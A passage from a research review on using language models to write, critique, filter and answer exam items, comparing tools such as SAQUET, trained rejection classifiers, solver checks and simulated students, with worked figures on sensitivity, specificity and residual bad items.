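QUEST-AI's reviewers took an average of 3.2 minutes per question. At that speed, with 64% of questions passing, one reviewer would spend about 5 minutes per accepted question. If only 23% passed, as with Laverghetta and Licato's items, it would take about 14 minutes. A revised item needs the same review as a new one, because rewriting can introduce a new flaw or change the key or the subject. Rewriting therefore saves time only if it raises the pass rate.

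Experts often disagree about which drafts are worth saving. Afrin and colleagues had pairs of physicians rate 512 questions written by GPT-4 as helpful starting points, meaning they needed only minor changes, or as unhelpful ones. The pairs agreed that 280 were helpful and 68 were unhelpful, but disagreed about the other 164 (kappa was only 0.223). Afrin and colleagues counted the disputed drafts as unhelpful, reasoning that an automatic filter should reject anything that might waste a reviewer's time.

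Balepur and colleagues also leave automatic rewriting to future work. For now, their toolkit flags items so that a person can review them or the benchmark's developers can discard them.

Discarding a draft seems the better default when the item has a false premise or tests the wrong subject, because little of it is worth keeping. Discarding does not help when the model makes the same mistake in every new draft. Revision makes more sense when an expert has already confirmed the premise and the answer key, and the remaining problem is local, such as an overlong option or a missing distractor.

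The rewrite instructions should state what the item is meant to test. The prompt in *Development of a Universal Prompt as a Scalable Generative AI-Assisted Tool* sets learning objectives when the model first writes a question, but not when it criticises and revises it. Teachers can add a check against those objectives, and Firoozi and colleagues' six stray items are a reason to do so.

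## Asking a model to find flaws in test items

Moore and Diana reviewed 14 studies of automated checking and repair of test items. The tools are good at finding flaws that anyone can see on the page, such as a "none of the above" option, but much worse at finding flaws that depend on the subject or the syllabus. Moore co-wrote five of the studies, so the review is not fully independent, but he and Diana are frank about the weaknesses of his own toolkit.

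In many of these studies, models checked items that people had written. Self-critique is probably harder, at least for factual errors, because the model that made the mistake also has to detect it.

### Why 94% accuracy can mean very little

*An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit* (Moore, Costello and colleagues, 2024) tests SAQUET, the toolkit mentioned earlier that checks items for the 19 flaws in the rubric. SAQUET looks for eight of the flaws with simple text checks and five with other language-processing tools. For the remaining six, it uses similar tools, and then GPT-4 verifies the result. The researchers ran it on 271 items in chemistry, statistics, computer science, the humanities and healthcare, which experts had already labelled.

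SAQUET made 19 judgements about each item, 5,149 in all, and 94.13% of them matched the experts' labels. The experts had found only 356 flaws, so a program that always answered "no flaw" would have matched 93.09% of the labels, as Moore and Diana point out. SAQUET made about 302 errors, compared with 356 for such a program.

SAQUET raised 476 flags and made 302 errors overall. The published totals imply that about 265 of its flags (56%) were correct and that it found about 74% of the flaws the experts had found. It matched the experts on all 19 labels for only 38% of the items.

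Earlier automatic measures were worse. One student wrote an item that asks "What is protons?" and offers "he discovered the charge of electron" as an option. Moore and colleagues found that it scored acceptably on five common measures of text quality, including predictability of wording and variety of vocabulary. SAQUET at least checks for faults that item writers care about.

Under the rubric, an item with two or more flaws is unacceptable. SAQUET flagged 92 of the 103 items that were unacceptable by the experts' labels and passed 112 of the 168 acceptable ones, for a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 67%. That is a respectable result for a screening tool, but the rubric counts every flaw equally, so an item whose only flaw is a second correct answer would pass, while a sound item with a slightly long key and a "none of the above" option would fail.

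### Flaws on the page and flaws in the content

SAQUET's performance varies enormously from flaw to flaw. The last column of this table follows from the scores that Moore and colleagues report for each subject:

| Flaw | Experts flagged | SAQUET flagged | Both flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option is the longest | 59 | 65 | 57 |
| Negatively worded question | 23 | 30 | 22 |
| "None of the above" | 13 | 12 | 12 |
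| Implausible distractors | 31 | 39 | 12 |
| Ambiguous wording | 40 | 53 | 19 |
| More than one correct answer | 12 | 64 | 10 |

Detecting the first three flaws takes little more than counting characters or matching words, and SAQUET found nearly all of them. Even for these flaws, the result depends on the definition. For chemistry and statistics, the experts flagged a long key only if the next-longest option was less than 80% as long, but for the other subjects they flagged a key that was longer by a single character.

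SAQUET found 10 of the 12 items with more than one correct answer, but it also wrongly flagged 54 others. Moore and colleagues attribute these false alarms to GPT-4, which often could not answer the question correctly and so could not determine whether it had only one right answer. They used a version from January 2024, and current models would probably raise fewer false alarms because they answer questions like these far more reliably.

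Ambiguity is harder to define, and better subject knowledge may help less in detecting it. Moore and colleagues first used GPT-4 to detect ambiguous wording and implausible distractors, but it flagged so many sound items that they replaced it with other measures. Those measures still missed more than half of the instances of each flaw.

Some apparent flaws are deliberate or harmless. For example, Moore and Diana note that a program may mistake an underscore in a line of code for a blank to fill in. A question about a diagram in a lecture video may work well beside the video but make no sense in a separate quiz. Moore and Diana recommend telling the checker the item's format and intended students, and allowing it to answer "not applicable" or "uncertain".

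A study of dental questions comes closer to self-critique. Jiashun Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 generate and refine multiple-choice questions, and two experts identified 44 flaws in 43 defective ones. According to Moore and Diana, GPT-4 detected 12 of the 44:

| Flaw | Experts found | GPT-4 detected |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate question | 7 | 7 |
| Flawed distractors | 8 | 3 |
| Wrong or missing answer | 6 | 1 |
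| Off-topic question | 23 | 1 |

A model can spot a duplicate by comparing two questions, but it has to know what the course covers to recognise an off-topic one. The overall rate of 27% depends heavily on the mix of flaws, since more than half were off-topic questions. All 43 questions were defective, so the test did not measure how often GPT-4 would flag a sound question.

### Finding a flawed item for the wrong reason

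In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, Aydin, Coşkun and Hamal (2026) tested newer models on 85 questions from a Turkish medical school's exam. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 checked each question three times for 13 flaws from the NBME guidelines, and the researchers used the most common verdict. Three medical education experts independently did the same check, and their majority view was the standard.

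The experts found at least one flaw in 50 of the questions and none in the other 35. Of the 50 flawed questions, Claude flagged 43, Gemini flagged 44, and Llama flagged only 5. Claude and Gemini also each flagged 12 of the 35 questions without flaws.

Much of this success came from one flaw that is easy to spot. The experts had flagged 28 questions for negative wording, such as asking which option is *not* a symptom, and both Claude and Gemini found all 28. Of the other 22 flawed questions, Claude flagged 15 and Gemini 16, though not necessarily for the right reason.

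The clearest example is a correct answer that stands out from the other options. The experts and Gemini each flagged 14 questions for this flaw, but only 3 questions were on both lists (kappa = .059). Picking 14 questions at random would have matched the experts on about 2. If Gemini's flags also guided a rewrite, the rewrite would often change answers that did not stand out to the experts and leave alone ones that did.

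The models' ratings also agreed poorly with the experts' ratings of whether each question tested its intended learning outcome, scoring between .12 and .38 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. These low scores don't only reflect errors by the models, because the experts scored only .09 with one another. All three experts gave the same rating to just one question. No two agreed on 49 questions, which were most of the set, and for those the researchers used the lowest of the three ratings as the standard.

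Aydin and colleagues had also removed 12 questions that matched no outcome in the national curriculum. These might have been the easiest off-topic questions to recognise, which would leave only subtler cases in the experiment. Wu and colleagues' result is more worrying for off-topic items, because experts in that study had identified specific questions that did not belong.

### Asking for an overall verdict

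Models may be more lenient when they rate an item as a whole than when they look for a particular flaw. In *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items*, Kim, Khalil and Shin had an expert and four OpenAI models rate 18 AI-written items for 12- to 14-year-olds. The reviewers rated each item's passage, question and ten possible answers on a three-point scale.

The expert gave the lowest rating to 11% of items on several of the scales, while the models almost never used it. One model, o3-mini, gave every set of answer options the same rating. The models' reviews tended to miss problems that the expert noticed, such as an answer that appeared word for word in the passage, vague scientific jargon, and descriptions that presented one culture's view as universal.

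With only one expert, it is impossible to separate the models' leniency from that expert's severity. But an answer that appears word for word in the passage is a visible flaw, and a prompt that specifically asked about this flaw would probably have caught it. A checklist therefore seems safer than a general request to rate the item's quality, provided someone measures how many false alarms each question produces.

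Models also seem unlikely to call a question ambiguous unless they are given a definition of ambiguity. Lombardi, Destere and colleagues (2026), in *Ambiguity Detection in Medical Exams via Large Language Models*, asked four models to look for ambiguity in 264 French medical exam questions using the models' own criteria. For the 2025 exam, no two models reported the same question as ambiguous, although their answers often differed. The researchers did not compare these reports with experts' judgements, so some of the unreported questions may have been unambiguous.

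### Learning from past decisions

Instead of asking a model what is wrong with an item, a testing programme can train one to predict which items it would reject. Maeda and Lu did this with the 52,759 state-test items mentioned earlier, of which the programme had rejected 34%. Their system also uses critiques written by a language model, but it does not take the critic's word for whether an item is good:

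1. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, reads the item along with its subject, school grade and curriculum standard, and writes a two-sentence review.
2. A second model, DeBERTa, learns to predict acceptance or rejection from the text of the item.
3. Another copy of DeBERTa learns to make the same prediction from the review alone.
4. A final layer combines what the two copies have learned into one probability of rejection. The system flags the item if this is at least 50%.

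The researchers trained the system on about 80% of the items and tested it on a separate 10% or so. They also asked Qwen directly, without training it on past decisions, whether to accept or reject each item. In the table, AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random rejected item as more suspect than a random accepted one, so random guessing would score .50.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
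|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Qwen directly | .17 | .83 | .50 |
| Trained on item text | .56 | .82 | .76 |
| Trained on critiques | .52 | .82 | .72 |
| Trained on both | .64 | .81 | .80 |

Qwen3-0.6B's own verdicts were no better than chance, since it flagged 17% of both the rejected and the accepted items. Its specificity of .83 may look good, but a checker that flagged 17% of items at random would score about the same. Direct requests may still work with much larger models, such as Claude or Gemini.

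Adding the critiques raised sensitivity from .56 to .64 with almost no loss of specificity. In a typical hundred items, this means catching about 22 of the 34 bad ones instead of 19. The gain was larger for some kinds of problem. Sensitivity to content errors, such as a confusing scenario or a mismatch with the curriculum, rose by 33 percentage points.

It is odd that the model's critiques were useful, since its verdicts were worthless and the critiques themselves were often poor. One described a phrase as ambiguous but concluded that the item met the criteria for clarity. Another identified no flaws in a reading question for eight-year-olds, yet adding that critique raised the predicted chance of rejection from 33% to 77%, even though the programme had accepted the item.

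The tone of the critiques explained little of their effect. More negative reviews went with slightly higher predictions of rejection, but the correlation was only .14 in mathematics and .05 in English. DeBERTa must have learned to use something else in the text. The critiques may have described the item in ways that made its problems easier to classify. They may also have passed on the grade and curriculum standard, which Qwen had seen but which were not in the item text given to DeBERTa. A fairer test would give DeBERTa the same background information with and without the critiques.

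The system worked much better in mathematics (sensitivity .77, specificity .79) than in English (.49 and .83). Maeda and Lu left out the reading passages because they were long, and an English question is hard to judge without its passage.

It was also weak at catching fairness problems. It flagged only 27% of the items that the programme had rejected for bias, sensitivity or accessibility problems, not much more than the 19% of good items it flagged by mistake. Most of the items rejected for these problems were in English. Maeda and Lu suggest that such judgements need cultural knowledge that is hard to learn from the item text, and recommend that people keep checking for fairness.

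An item that the system predicts will be rejected is not necessarily bad. The system was especially good at spotting "abandoned" items, with a sensitivity of .75, but some of these were sound questions that the programme had no room for. The reasons for rejection come from only the 19% of rejected items that had a usable comment explaining the decision.

Gorgun (2024), in *Leveraging Natural Language Processing Methods to Evaluate Automatically Generated Cloze Questions*, used a similar approach with far less data. A cloze question is a sentence with a blank to fill in. Crowd workers had rated a set of computer-generated ones as good or bad, and Gorgun trained Llama 2-7B, an open model, to predict their ratings. On 363 new questions it gave these results:

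| | Bad question | Good question |
|---|---|---|
| Model rejects it | 196 | 57 |
| Model accepts it | 34 | 76 |

Llama judged about 75% of the questions correctly, a modest improvement over the 63% it would have scored by rejecting everything. Gorgun's simplest method, which used features such as sentence length and vocabulary, reached 61% on a similar set and was probably no better than rejecting everything. Llama caught 85% of the bad questions but also rejected 43% of the good ones. Gorgun considers that loss acceptable when a program can generate many questions.

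The ratings were not perfect either. The crowd workers could see the sentences the questions came from, and Gorgun thinks this may have led them to approve some questions that were too short to answer. One of the short questions that Llama misclassified read, in full, "____ supported that policy."

Gorgun and Bulut (2025), in *Instruction-tuned large-language models for quality control in automatic item generation*, trained Llama 3-8B on cloze questions and report that it correctly classified most of the good ones and most of the bad ones. They see this check as a step between writing items and trying them out on students.

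Training on past decisions lets a checker learn a programme's standards without anyone writing them down. It also requires a large collection of old decisions, which few schools have, and the checker will repeat any mistakes in them. Self-critique needs only a prompt, so teachers will probably use it more often, but they will rarely know how sensitive or specific it is.

### Comparing items with one another

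Some problems are easier to find by looking at the whole set of items. AI-GENIE is a system for writing personality questionnaires that removes redundant or badly fitting items without asking a model for a critique. Russell-Lasalandra and Golino (2026), in *Prompt Engineering for Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes a pool of items, such as statements about how easily a person worries.
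2. Another model turns each item into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program uses these to build a network in which similar items have strong links.
3. The program finds clusters in the network and measures how well they match the groups that the items were meant to form, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one.
4. When several items have nearly the same links, it keeps the most distinctive and removes the others. It repeats this until no redundant items remain.
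5. It rebuilds the network many times from resampled data and removes items that often move from one cluster to another.
6. It measures the match again.

Russell-Lasalandra and Golino tested the system with four OpenAI models, six kinds of prompt and several other settings, running each combination 100 times. Under every condition, the clusters matched the intended groups better after filtering. The improvement was smaller when the original items were better. The best prompts showed the model the items it had already written and told it not to repeat them, which left fewer items for the filter to remove.

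Part of the improvement is built into the method, because removing items that fit badly tends to produce tidier clusters. No people answered the questions, so the result shows only that the items have suitably related meanings. Testing whether they measure personality would require real answers. Brooks also found that the choice of software in the second step strongly affects which items remain.

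AI-GENIE could help remove near-duplicate exam questions. It would not detect an incorrect answer key, because it does not check whether anything is true. A nonsense item could also pass if its vocabulary placed it firmly in the right cluster. For example, a question about the nonexistent "lesser aorta" would probably be placed close to other questions about the heart.

### How many bad items get through

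A developer who uses one of these checks needs to know how many of the items that pass are still bad. Suppose that a share π of the original items is bad. A check with sensitivity s misses a share 1 − s of those, so bad items that pass make up π(1 − s) of the original set. The remaining 1 − π of the items are good. If the check has specificity c, good items that pass make up (1 − π)c of the original set. The share of bad items among all those that pass is therefore

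π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + (1 − π)c)

For Maeda and Lu's system, π is .34, s is .64 and c is .81. Bad items that pass make up .34 × .36 = .122 of the original set, and good items that pass make up .66 × .81 = .535. The share is .122/(.122 + .535), or about 19%. (The earlier calculation with whole items gave 18% because of rounding.)

The lower threshold described earlier flags every item with at least a 25% chance of rejection. It has a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of .42, and the share of bad items becomes .034/(.034 + .277), or about 11%.

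Here is the same calculation for the other checks:

| Check | Bad items before | Bad items among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Qwen directly (Maeda and Lu) | 34% | 34% |
| Trained on text and critiques (Maeda and Lu) | 34% | 19% |
| The same, lower threshold | 34% | 11% |
| Llama 2-7B (Gorgun) | 63% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Aydin and colleagues) | 59% | 23% |
| SAQUET (Moore and colleagues) | 38% | 9% |

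These figures can't be used to rank the tools, because "bad" means something different in each study. For SAQUET, a bad item has two or more flaws from a rubric, and for Maeda and Lu, it is one that a testing programme rejected for almost any reason. An item with a wrong key could easily be among the 91% of passed items that count as good in SAQUET's row.

The share of bad items left after screening depends as much on the starting share as on the quality of the check. In Maeda and Lu's data, screening reduced the share of bad items from 30% to about 21% in English and from 39% to about 16% in mathematics. English started with a lower share but ended with a higher one because the check was much weaker for English items.

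A check with a good overall figure may still miss most items with a particular kind of defect. For any one kind, screening multiplies the number of bad items per good item by (1 − s)/c, where s is the check's sensitivity to that defect and c is the share of good items it passes. For fairness problems, Maeda and Lu's system has a multiplier of .73/.81, or .90, so 10 unfair items per 100 good ones before screening would become 9 per 100 afterwards. For Wu and colleagues' off-topic questions, GPT-4's sensitivity was 1/23, so the multiplier would be .96 even with no false alarms.

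### When many false alarms are acceptable

Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends mainly on the cost of a new draft compared with the cost of an expert's review. Suppose that a developer needs 100 good items, that experts review everything that passes the automatic check, and that they catch every remaining bad item. With Maeda and Lu's rates, the work would be:

| Screening | Drafts needed | Expert reviews |
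|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 152 |
| Default threshold | 187 | 123 |
| Lower threshold | 361 | 112 |

The default threshold takes 35 more drafts than no screening and saves 29 reviews, which is worthwhile if a review costs more than about 1.2 drafts. The lower threshold takes another 174 drafts to save 11 more reviews, so it is worthwhile only if a review costs more than about 16 drafts. That is probably true for items from a language model, because a few minutes of an expert's time cost far more than generating 16 short pieces of text. For items that people write, the lower threshold would be far too expensive. Maeda and Lu suggest using the default threshold for these items, as an early warning that an item may need revision.

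These rates come from an established testing programme, and a model's drafts might contain a different mix of defects. A developer would need experts to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged drafts before relying on the rates.

The case for a low threshold is stronger if no expert will check the items, as with a practice quiz that a chatbot writes on request. In that case, 19 of every 100 items that students see would be bad with the default threshold, compared with 11 with the lower one. Even 11 is a lot, and the system would need a sensitivity of about .96 to reduce it to 5 at the same specificity of .42.

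False alarms can also change what a test measures. Maeda and Lu's system tended to give higher probabilities of rejection to items that fewer students had answered correctly (the correlation was −.30). A developer who replaces flagged items could therefore end up with an easier test, even if every item in it is sound. The lower threshold discards 58% of good items, so it makes sense to check the topics and expected difficulty of the remaining items against the test's plan, and to have an expert reinstate some rejected items to fill any gaps.

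## Having a model answer the items it wrote

A developer can check a newly written item by having a model answer it, instead of asking a model whether the item is good. A program hides the answer key, usually shuffles the options, and has a model (the *solver*) choose one. If the solver picks the keyed option, the item passes. Otherwise the program drops the item or sends it to an expert. MCQG-SRefine has a similar step, but it passes the solver's reasoning to the critic instead of dropping the item.

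This check targets wrong answer keys, which the rubrics of item-writing flaws leave out. It requires no definition of a good item and takes only one short call to a model.

### An early filter that barely worked

Alberti and colleagues (2019) kept a generated question only if another model could find the intended answer in the source passage. Offerijns, Verberne and Verhoef (2020) credited them with the idea and adapted it to multiple choice in *Better Distractions*. They used GPT-2 to write questions and distractors, and trained a small solver to use the passage to choose among the four options. They reasoned that a good solver given the passage should almost always answer a sound question correctly, so a wrong answer would usually mean a bad question.

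Four people then rated 310 of the questions, half accepted by the filter and half rejected. They judged 70% of the accepted questions and 69% of the rejected ones to be well formed and understandable. They thought the keyed answer made sense for 50% of the accepted questions and 56% of the rejected ones, but they agreed too poorly on this point for the figures to mean much. One accepted question was "What did the Wahhabism mean for the Muslims?", with the answer "wars".

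This failure probably has two causes. The solver had to pick an option for every question, so it would match the key of a nonsense question a quarter of the time by luck. It was also weak at reading comprehension. A larger model of the same family scored only about 74% on human-written questions of this kind, so many of the rejected questions were probably fine. Current models are far better at this, but they can still match a key by luck or for a bad reason.

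### More attempts, confidence scores and margins

Having the solver answer each item several times makes it less likely to pass by luck. If it answers five times and must match the key at least four times, random guessing on a four-option item succeeds only 1.6% of the time (5 × .25⁴ × .75 + .25⁵). Repetition can also expose a key that the model made up, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday. It does not help when the solver makes the same mistake every time.

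A developer with access to a model's internal probabilities can measure its confidence in a single attempt. Wei, Stamper and Carvalho (2026), in *Generate-Then-Validate*, did this with Phi-2, a small open model that both wrote the questions and checked them:

1. Phi-2 writes 200 questions for each of 41 learning objectives from an environmental science course, or 8,200 in all, and chooses a key for each.
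2. A program removes duplicates and questions with obvious faults, such as an "all of the above" option. This leaves 6,043.
3. The program shuffles the options, adds "none of the above", and reads off the probability that Phi-2 gives to each option. It keeps a question only if one of the original options gets more than 90%. This leaves 3,426.
4. The program checks whether each question fits its own learning objective better than the other 40. This leaves 3,205.

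The "none of the above" option in step 3 matters because the probabilities always add up to 1. Without it, Phi-2 could seem confident about a question with no correct answer, just because one option was less wrong than the others.

In one example, the question is which factor contributes most to mangrove degradation. Phi-2 gave 28% to climate change, 24% to urbanization, 20% to overfishing, 15% to "none of the above" and 13% to pollution. The question fails the check, and probably should, since a student could defend several of those answers.

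For step 4, the program measures how much more probable the text of a question Q becomes when a learning objective L comes before it:

relevance = log P(Q | L) − log P(Q)

A question stays if the objective it was written for has the highest relevance.

To test the confidence check, Wei and colleagues compared Phi-2's answers with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. Agreement rose from a kappa of .67 before the check to .91 with a threshold of 95%, which left about 2,856 questions. The check seems to remove many doubtful answer keys, although agreement would also rise if the remaining questions were easier.

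Another variant uses the margin between the key and the next-best option. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, 2026) had GPT-4o mini write questions and GPT-5 mini score each option separately from 0 to 10 for correctness. They kept a question only if the key scored at least 2 points higher than every other option.

Scoring each option separately helps catch items with two right answers. A model that has to choose one option may pick the keyed one without revealing that another is just as good, but a model that scores them separately can give both a 10. However, the rule sets no minimum score, so an item with no correct answer could pass if the key scored 4 and the other options scored 2.

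### When the solver repeats the mistake

Suppose that a share w of the keys are wrong, and that the solver repeats the error with probability q. The share of all items that have a wrong key and still pass is then

w × q

If 10 of every 100 keys are wrong, a solver that repeats 90% of the errors lets 9 wrong keys through, while one that repeats 30% lets 3 through. When the same model writes and solves the items, it is likely to repeat a large share of its errors, because the misconception that produced a wrong key will also produce the matching answer. A solver whose errors are independent of the writer's is therefore more useful than extra attempts by the same model.

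Wei and colleagues' data give a rough idea of both numbers. Seven middle-school science teachers answered 64 of the questions that had passed every check. Phi-2's answer differed from the teachers' majority answer on 6 questions and Gemini's on 7, and the two models gave the same wrong answer on 4.

If the teachers were right, 6 of the 64 keys were wrong (w = 9.4%), even though Phi-2 had confirmed all 64 with more than 90% confidence. Gemini repeated 4 of the 6 errors (q = 67%), so a second check by Gemini would have missed those 4. The published figures imply that Gemini would have flagged 5 questions, 2 with wrong keys and 3 with right ones. The teachers may have made some mistakes themselves, since they teach younger students than the course is meant for.

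A study of clinical pharmacology exams by Gérard and colleagues (2026) gave a similar result. According to Moore and Diana, the researchers treated a question as suspect when two models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. This rule had a sensitivity of 35.3%, a specificity of 92.9% and a precision of 54.6% on 87 entries, which fits the counts in the second row:

| Check | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged |
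|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers Phi-2's questions | 2 of 6 | 3 of 58 |
| Two models agree against an exam key | 6 of 17 | 5 of 70 |

Both checks found about a third of the defective items and raised few false alarms. The counts are too small for the similarity between their results to mean much. In the pharmacology exams, removing the flagged items would have reduced the share of defective items only from 19.5% to 14.5%. It is still worth having an expert review the flagged items, because more than half of them were defective.

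Lombardi and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule on their French medical exams. They tagged a question as ambiguous if at least two of four models gave different wrong answers. They argued that models that give the same wrong answer may just share a misconception.

The two rules probably detect different defects. As in the NBME's student data, agreement on an answer other than the keyed one suggests that the key is wrong, and a split between answers suggests that the item has two right answers. These inferences hold only if the models are as reliable as strong students.

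Lombardi and colleagues' rule is also much less selective. It tagged at least 171 of the 264 questions (65%), so reviewing only the tagged questions would save little work. Their scoring allowed for questions with several correct options, which give models many ways to be partly wrong. Without expert verdicts on the same questions, we cannot tell how many tags were right.

Using a solver from another company should lower q, though not to zero. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, GPT-4o missed 12 questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed 13. Both models missed 6 of the same questions, so Claude correctly answered half of the questions GPT-4o missed.

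### Which defects get through

The heart item from the first section shows what the basic check, with one attempt and no extra option, would probably do with each kind of defect:

| Defect | Example | Solver's likely answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key, by a slip | The key lists "right ventricle" | Left ventricle | Caught |
| Wrong key that the solver believes | "What colour is the blood entering the right atrium?", keyed "blue" | Blue | Passes |
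| Two right answers | "…pumps blood into an artery?", keyed "left ventricle" | Left ventricle | Often passes |
| No correct answer | "Aortic valve" replaces "left ventricle" as the key | Aortic valve, as the closest option | Often passes |
| Invented premise | "…pumps blood into the lesser aorta?" | Left ventricle | Passes |
| Nonsense stem with a clue in the options | "Which chamber the aorta of when?", with an overlong key | The longest option | Often passes |
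| Wrong subject | The sound item appears in a test on plants | Left ventricle | Passes |

Scoring each option separately should catch items with a second right answer, and adding a "none of the above" option should catch items with no right answer. Neither helps much with the lesser aorta item, because a familiar answer is available and nothing leads the solver to reject it.

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* describes an experiment with an imaginary organ, the Glianorex. The researchers used leading language models to write textbooks and multiple-choice questions about it, then tested other models and physicians. The physicians scored 27%, about the score expected from guessing among four options, while the models averaged 64%. The models often relied on superficial clues, test-taking strategies and made-up reasoning.

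If a model had invented the Glianorex by mistake while writing an exam, a solver like these would still have chosen the keyed answer on nearly two thirds of the items.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan found something similar with real facts. 200 of their questions were about news from after the models' training, and each had a "not enough information" option. Without a search tool, the five models declined to answer between 43% and 77% of these questions. They got 69% to 79% of the rest right, far above the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options. Some of the news may have been predictable, but agreement with an answer key is weak evidence that the solver knows the answer.

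The option to decline still looks worth adding. On questions about widely known facts, the models used it at most 0.5% of the time, so a developer would lose very few good items.

Another safeguard is to compare a model's answers with and without the source document. Guinet, Omidvar-Tehrani and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Task-Specific Exam Generation*, tested models on exams written from collections of documents, sometimes giving them no documents and sometimes the exact document behind each question. They used the comparison to evaluate the models, but it could also help to screen items. If a model answers an item correctly only with the document, the document probably supports the keyed answer. If it answers correctly both times, it may have learned the fact in training, or the options may give away the answer.

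Catching items on the wrong subject requires a separate check. Wei and colleagues' fourth step, a relevance check, was only partly successful. The teachers saw 32 questions that had passed it, each alongside the objective it was written for. For 11 of them, most of the teachers said the question did not test that objective. The teachers agreed only moderately with one another on this, so some of the 11 may be matters of interpretation.

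### When a good item fails

A solver's answer may also differ from the key because the item is hard. Moore and Diana warn that a model's failure to solve an item is not itself evidence of a defect.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice question that no model or only one model had answered correctly before they compared 15 models on statistics exams. Two of them had wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam from 2011. The other suspect questions were difficult, depended on an image, or required a result from an earlier question that the models had not seen. The review was worthwhile, but automatically discarding every suspect question would have removed sound ones too.

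Automatically discarding the items a solver gets wrong can make a test easier, as with Maeda and Lu's classifier. Suppose a batch has 70 easy items and 30 hard ones, all sound, and the solver gets 98% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones right. About 69 easy items and 18 hard ones remain, so the share of hard items falls from 30% to 21%. A stronger solver reduces this loss.

In *Unleashing LLM Reasoning Capability via Scalable Question Synthesis from Scratch*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2024) generated two million mathematics questions for training other models. They wanted questions that were solvable but not too simple, so they estimated difficulty from the *fail rate*, the share of wrong answers when a model attempts the same problem many times. They calculated this rate on existing problems with known answers, trained a model to predict it for new questions, and discarded some of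 the easiest ones.

A high fail rate is good evidence that an established problem with a reliable answer is difficult, but a new question with a high fail rate could equally be broken, so Ding and colleagues needed a separate test of solvability. They first trained their question-writing models on pairs of original and improved questions, in which the improved version was either more solvable or harder. Some of the questions these models wrote still made no sense.

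They then had another model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, judge whether each question was meaningful and gave enough information to solve it. This model was an odd choice because one of the two question writers was built from it, and because it had made questions less solvable when the researchers tried using it to improve them. The filter may still have caught the worst cases, and a few nonsense questions do less harm in a million training examples than in a 40-item exam.

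### Models that answer like students

An expert solver can help check an answer key, but it gives little idea of how students will respond. In *Generating and Evaluating Tests for K-12 Students with Language Model Simulations*, Zelikman, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer as students do. Their test measures how quickly students read simple sentences. Students mark as many sentences true or false as they can in three minutes, and their score is the number right minus the number wrong.

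The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 183,782 responses from 1,962 people, from first-graders to adults. Given some of a person's earlier answers and response times, the model learned to predict that person's answer and response time on another true-or-false sentence. To try out a new sentence, a program adds it to the records of many past test-takers and averages the model's predictions. If the simulated test-takers often get the sentence wrong, it may be ambiguous or have a wrong key. GPT-4 had written 861 true sentences and altered each to make it false, and the simulation exposed many "false" sentences that were true.

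Zelikman and colleagues tested this filter on 44 adults recruited online. Each adult took a test written by experts, a test of sentences that passed the filter, and a test of sentences the filter marked as ambiguous. Scores on the filtered test correlated at .92 with scores on the expert test, compared with .75 for the test of ambiguous sentences. This is much better evidence than agreement between two models because it comes from people's scores.

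The predictions for individual sentences were less accurate. In a school trial, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was only .32, though a standard readability formula did no better than chance. The method also requires a large set of past responses, and the researchers have demonstrated it only on this simple true-or-false test.

For the school trial, the researchers also reviewed the 260 best sentences by hand and removed 31. They found 20 of these ambiguous, including "A hill is flat and square." Two others were dangerous to show to young children. One was "Babies drink gasoline", which most students would correctly mark as false, so a check based on answers alone would give no reason to reject it. 234 students then took both the AI-written test and the expert one, and their scores on the two had a correlation of .93. That result therefore depends on human review as well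 as the simulation.

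## A large item pipeline with adversarial self-review

*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes CLAIM, a system that writes English questions for US schools and combines self-critique with an outside judge and a record of past mistakes. Over three weeks in early 2026, ten language models produced 65,735 items for grades 1 to 12, and the judge scored 43,227 of them. The items cover 755 of the Common Core standards, which set out what students should learn in each grade.

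### Draft, then attack

Each request gives the model a grade, a standard, a difficulty level and an item type. The types are multiple choice, multiple select (more than one correct option) and fill-in-the-blank, where the answer key must list every acceptable answer.

In the first stage, the model acts as a "Chief Curriculum Architect". It restates the standard, lists three or four likely misconceptions, plans and drafts the item, and checks it against a 12-point list. For each distractor, it must explain what a student who chose it was probably thinking. For a fill-in item, it writes a complete passage, removes one important word, and rewords anything that gives the word away.

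In the second stage, the program continues the same conversation, so the model can still see its draft and sometimes its reasoning. The program prompts the model to act as a hostile reviewer and attack the draft in five named ways. The model returns a corrected item, and if this step fails, the program keeps the first draft. Multiple-choice items get a lighter check.

Here is an invented draft to show how the attacks work:

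> Rain had flooded the tent, and a fox had taken the food. "What a perfect holiday," said Mara. Everyone laughed at the irony. Mara's remark is an example of verbal ____.
>
> Key: irony; sarcastic
>
> Explanation: "Irony" has six letters and is the only possible answer. The remark proves that Mara hates camping.

| Attack | What the model must do | Effect on this item |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Try each listed answer in the blank and delete any that does not fit | Deletes "sarcastic", because the blank needs a noun |
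| Completeness | Think of three to five answers an expert might give and add those that fit | Adds "sarcasm" but not "metaphor" or "hyperbole" |
| Familiar phrases | Check whether the words before the blank give the answer away | Removes "verbal", which suggests "irony" |
| Consistency | Check whether the passage reveals the answer | Cuts "at the irony" |
| Explanation | Check letter counts and overconfident claims | Corrects six letters to five, drops "only possible answer", and changes "proves" to "suggests" |

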